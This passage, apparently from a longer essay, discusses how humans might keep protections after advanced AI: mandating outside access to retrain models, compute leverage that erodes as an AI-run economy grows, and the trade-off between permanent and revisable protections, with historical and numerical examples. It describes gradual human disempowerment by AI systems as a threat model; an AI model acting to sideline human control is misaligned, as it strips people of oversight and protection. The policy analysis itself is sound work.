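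A less direct method is to stop a few companies from controlling the goals of everyone's AI. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025), according to a summary, argues that governments should make developers give outside firms deep access to their models, including the means to retrain them. People could then choose among competing firms that adapted the same powerful model to each user's interests, which would give more people the loyal advisers that Greenblatt's earlier argument relies on. Developers wouldn't have to let anyone download their models, a step that could help criminals. The law would have to take effect while voters could still demand it.

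This leverage can also erode. If humans control half of the world's computing power and the other half grows by 30% a year while theirs stays the same, their share falls to 7% after ten years. The AI-run economy could then do without the humans' share. A veto over all new chips would avoid this, but it would also give rivals a much stronger motive to build chips in secret. Humans would need to maintain inspections indefinitely, and a lapse in any decade might be enough to lose the leverage. The advantage of having leverage is that people who notice an attempt to take their protections away would still have a way to resist it.

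### The price of permanence

If nobody can change a protection, its writers' mistakes become permanent. In March 1861, hoping to keep the slave states in the Union, the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it, but the Civil War intervened, and in 1865 the country abolished slavery instead. If the 1861 amendment had been ratified and an AGI had enforced it ever since, slavery might still be legal.

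Today's moral views probably contain errors too. MacAskill worries that moral progress may depend on new generations who don't inherit all their parents' opinions, just as the physicist Max Planck said science advances as older scientists die. Once people can design the minds that come after them, they may give those minds the opinions of their own time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) similarly argues that under AI-run government, values fixed in 2026 would persist after people's moral understanding had moved beyond them.

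Norms can become locked in even if nobody wants them to be permanent. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a society whose norms change over time and whose members use AI frequently. It finds that lock-in is a particular risk when the AIs do not adapt to those changes. AIs that do adapt avoid this, but they would also follow society if it stopped caring about the people they were supposed to protect.

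Even a protection that its beneficiaries like could turn out to be unjust. Suppose a constitution reserves a tenth of the Earth's land for humans for ever, and it later becomes clear that billions of AIs have lives that matter just as much but have nowhere to put the computers they run on. Or suppose it guarantees a fixed sum of money, which would eventually be worth as little as the interest on the Dutch water board's bond. The founders could avoid the second mistake by linking the sum to economic output, but they can't anticipate every mistake.

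A possible compromise is to allow changes through a slow procedure. Suppose a convention reviews the protection every 50 years and has a 1% chance of wrongly abolishing it each time. The protection would have an 82% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 13% chance of lasting 10,000. Whether that is better than never reviewing the protection depends on how likely the original text is to contain a serious error. If that chance is 20%, and the reviews would correct the error within a century or two, most people would probably prefer the reviews, at least for the first thousand years.

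The procedure could be safer if it let those in power raise the level of protection whenever they liked but lower it only with the consent of the people protected. This would work for an income or a reserve, provided that people could refuse without fear and understood what they were agreeing to. But MacAskill points out that a future ruler may be able to design citizens who sincerely support the regime. Such a ruler would never need to break the rule, because they could create people who agreed to give up their protection.
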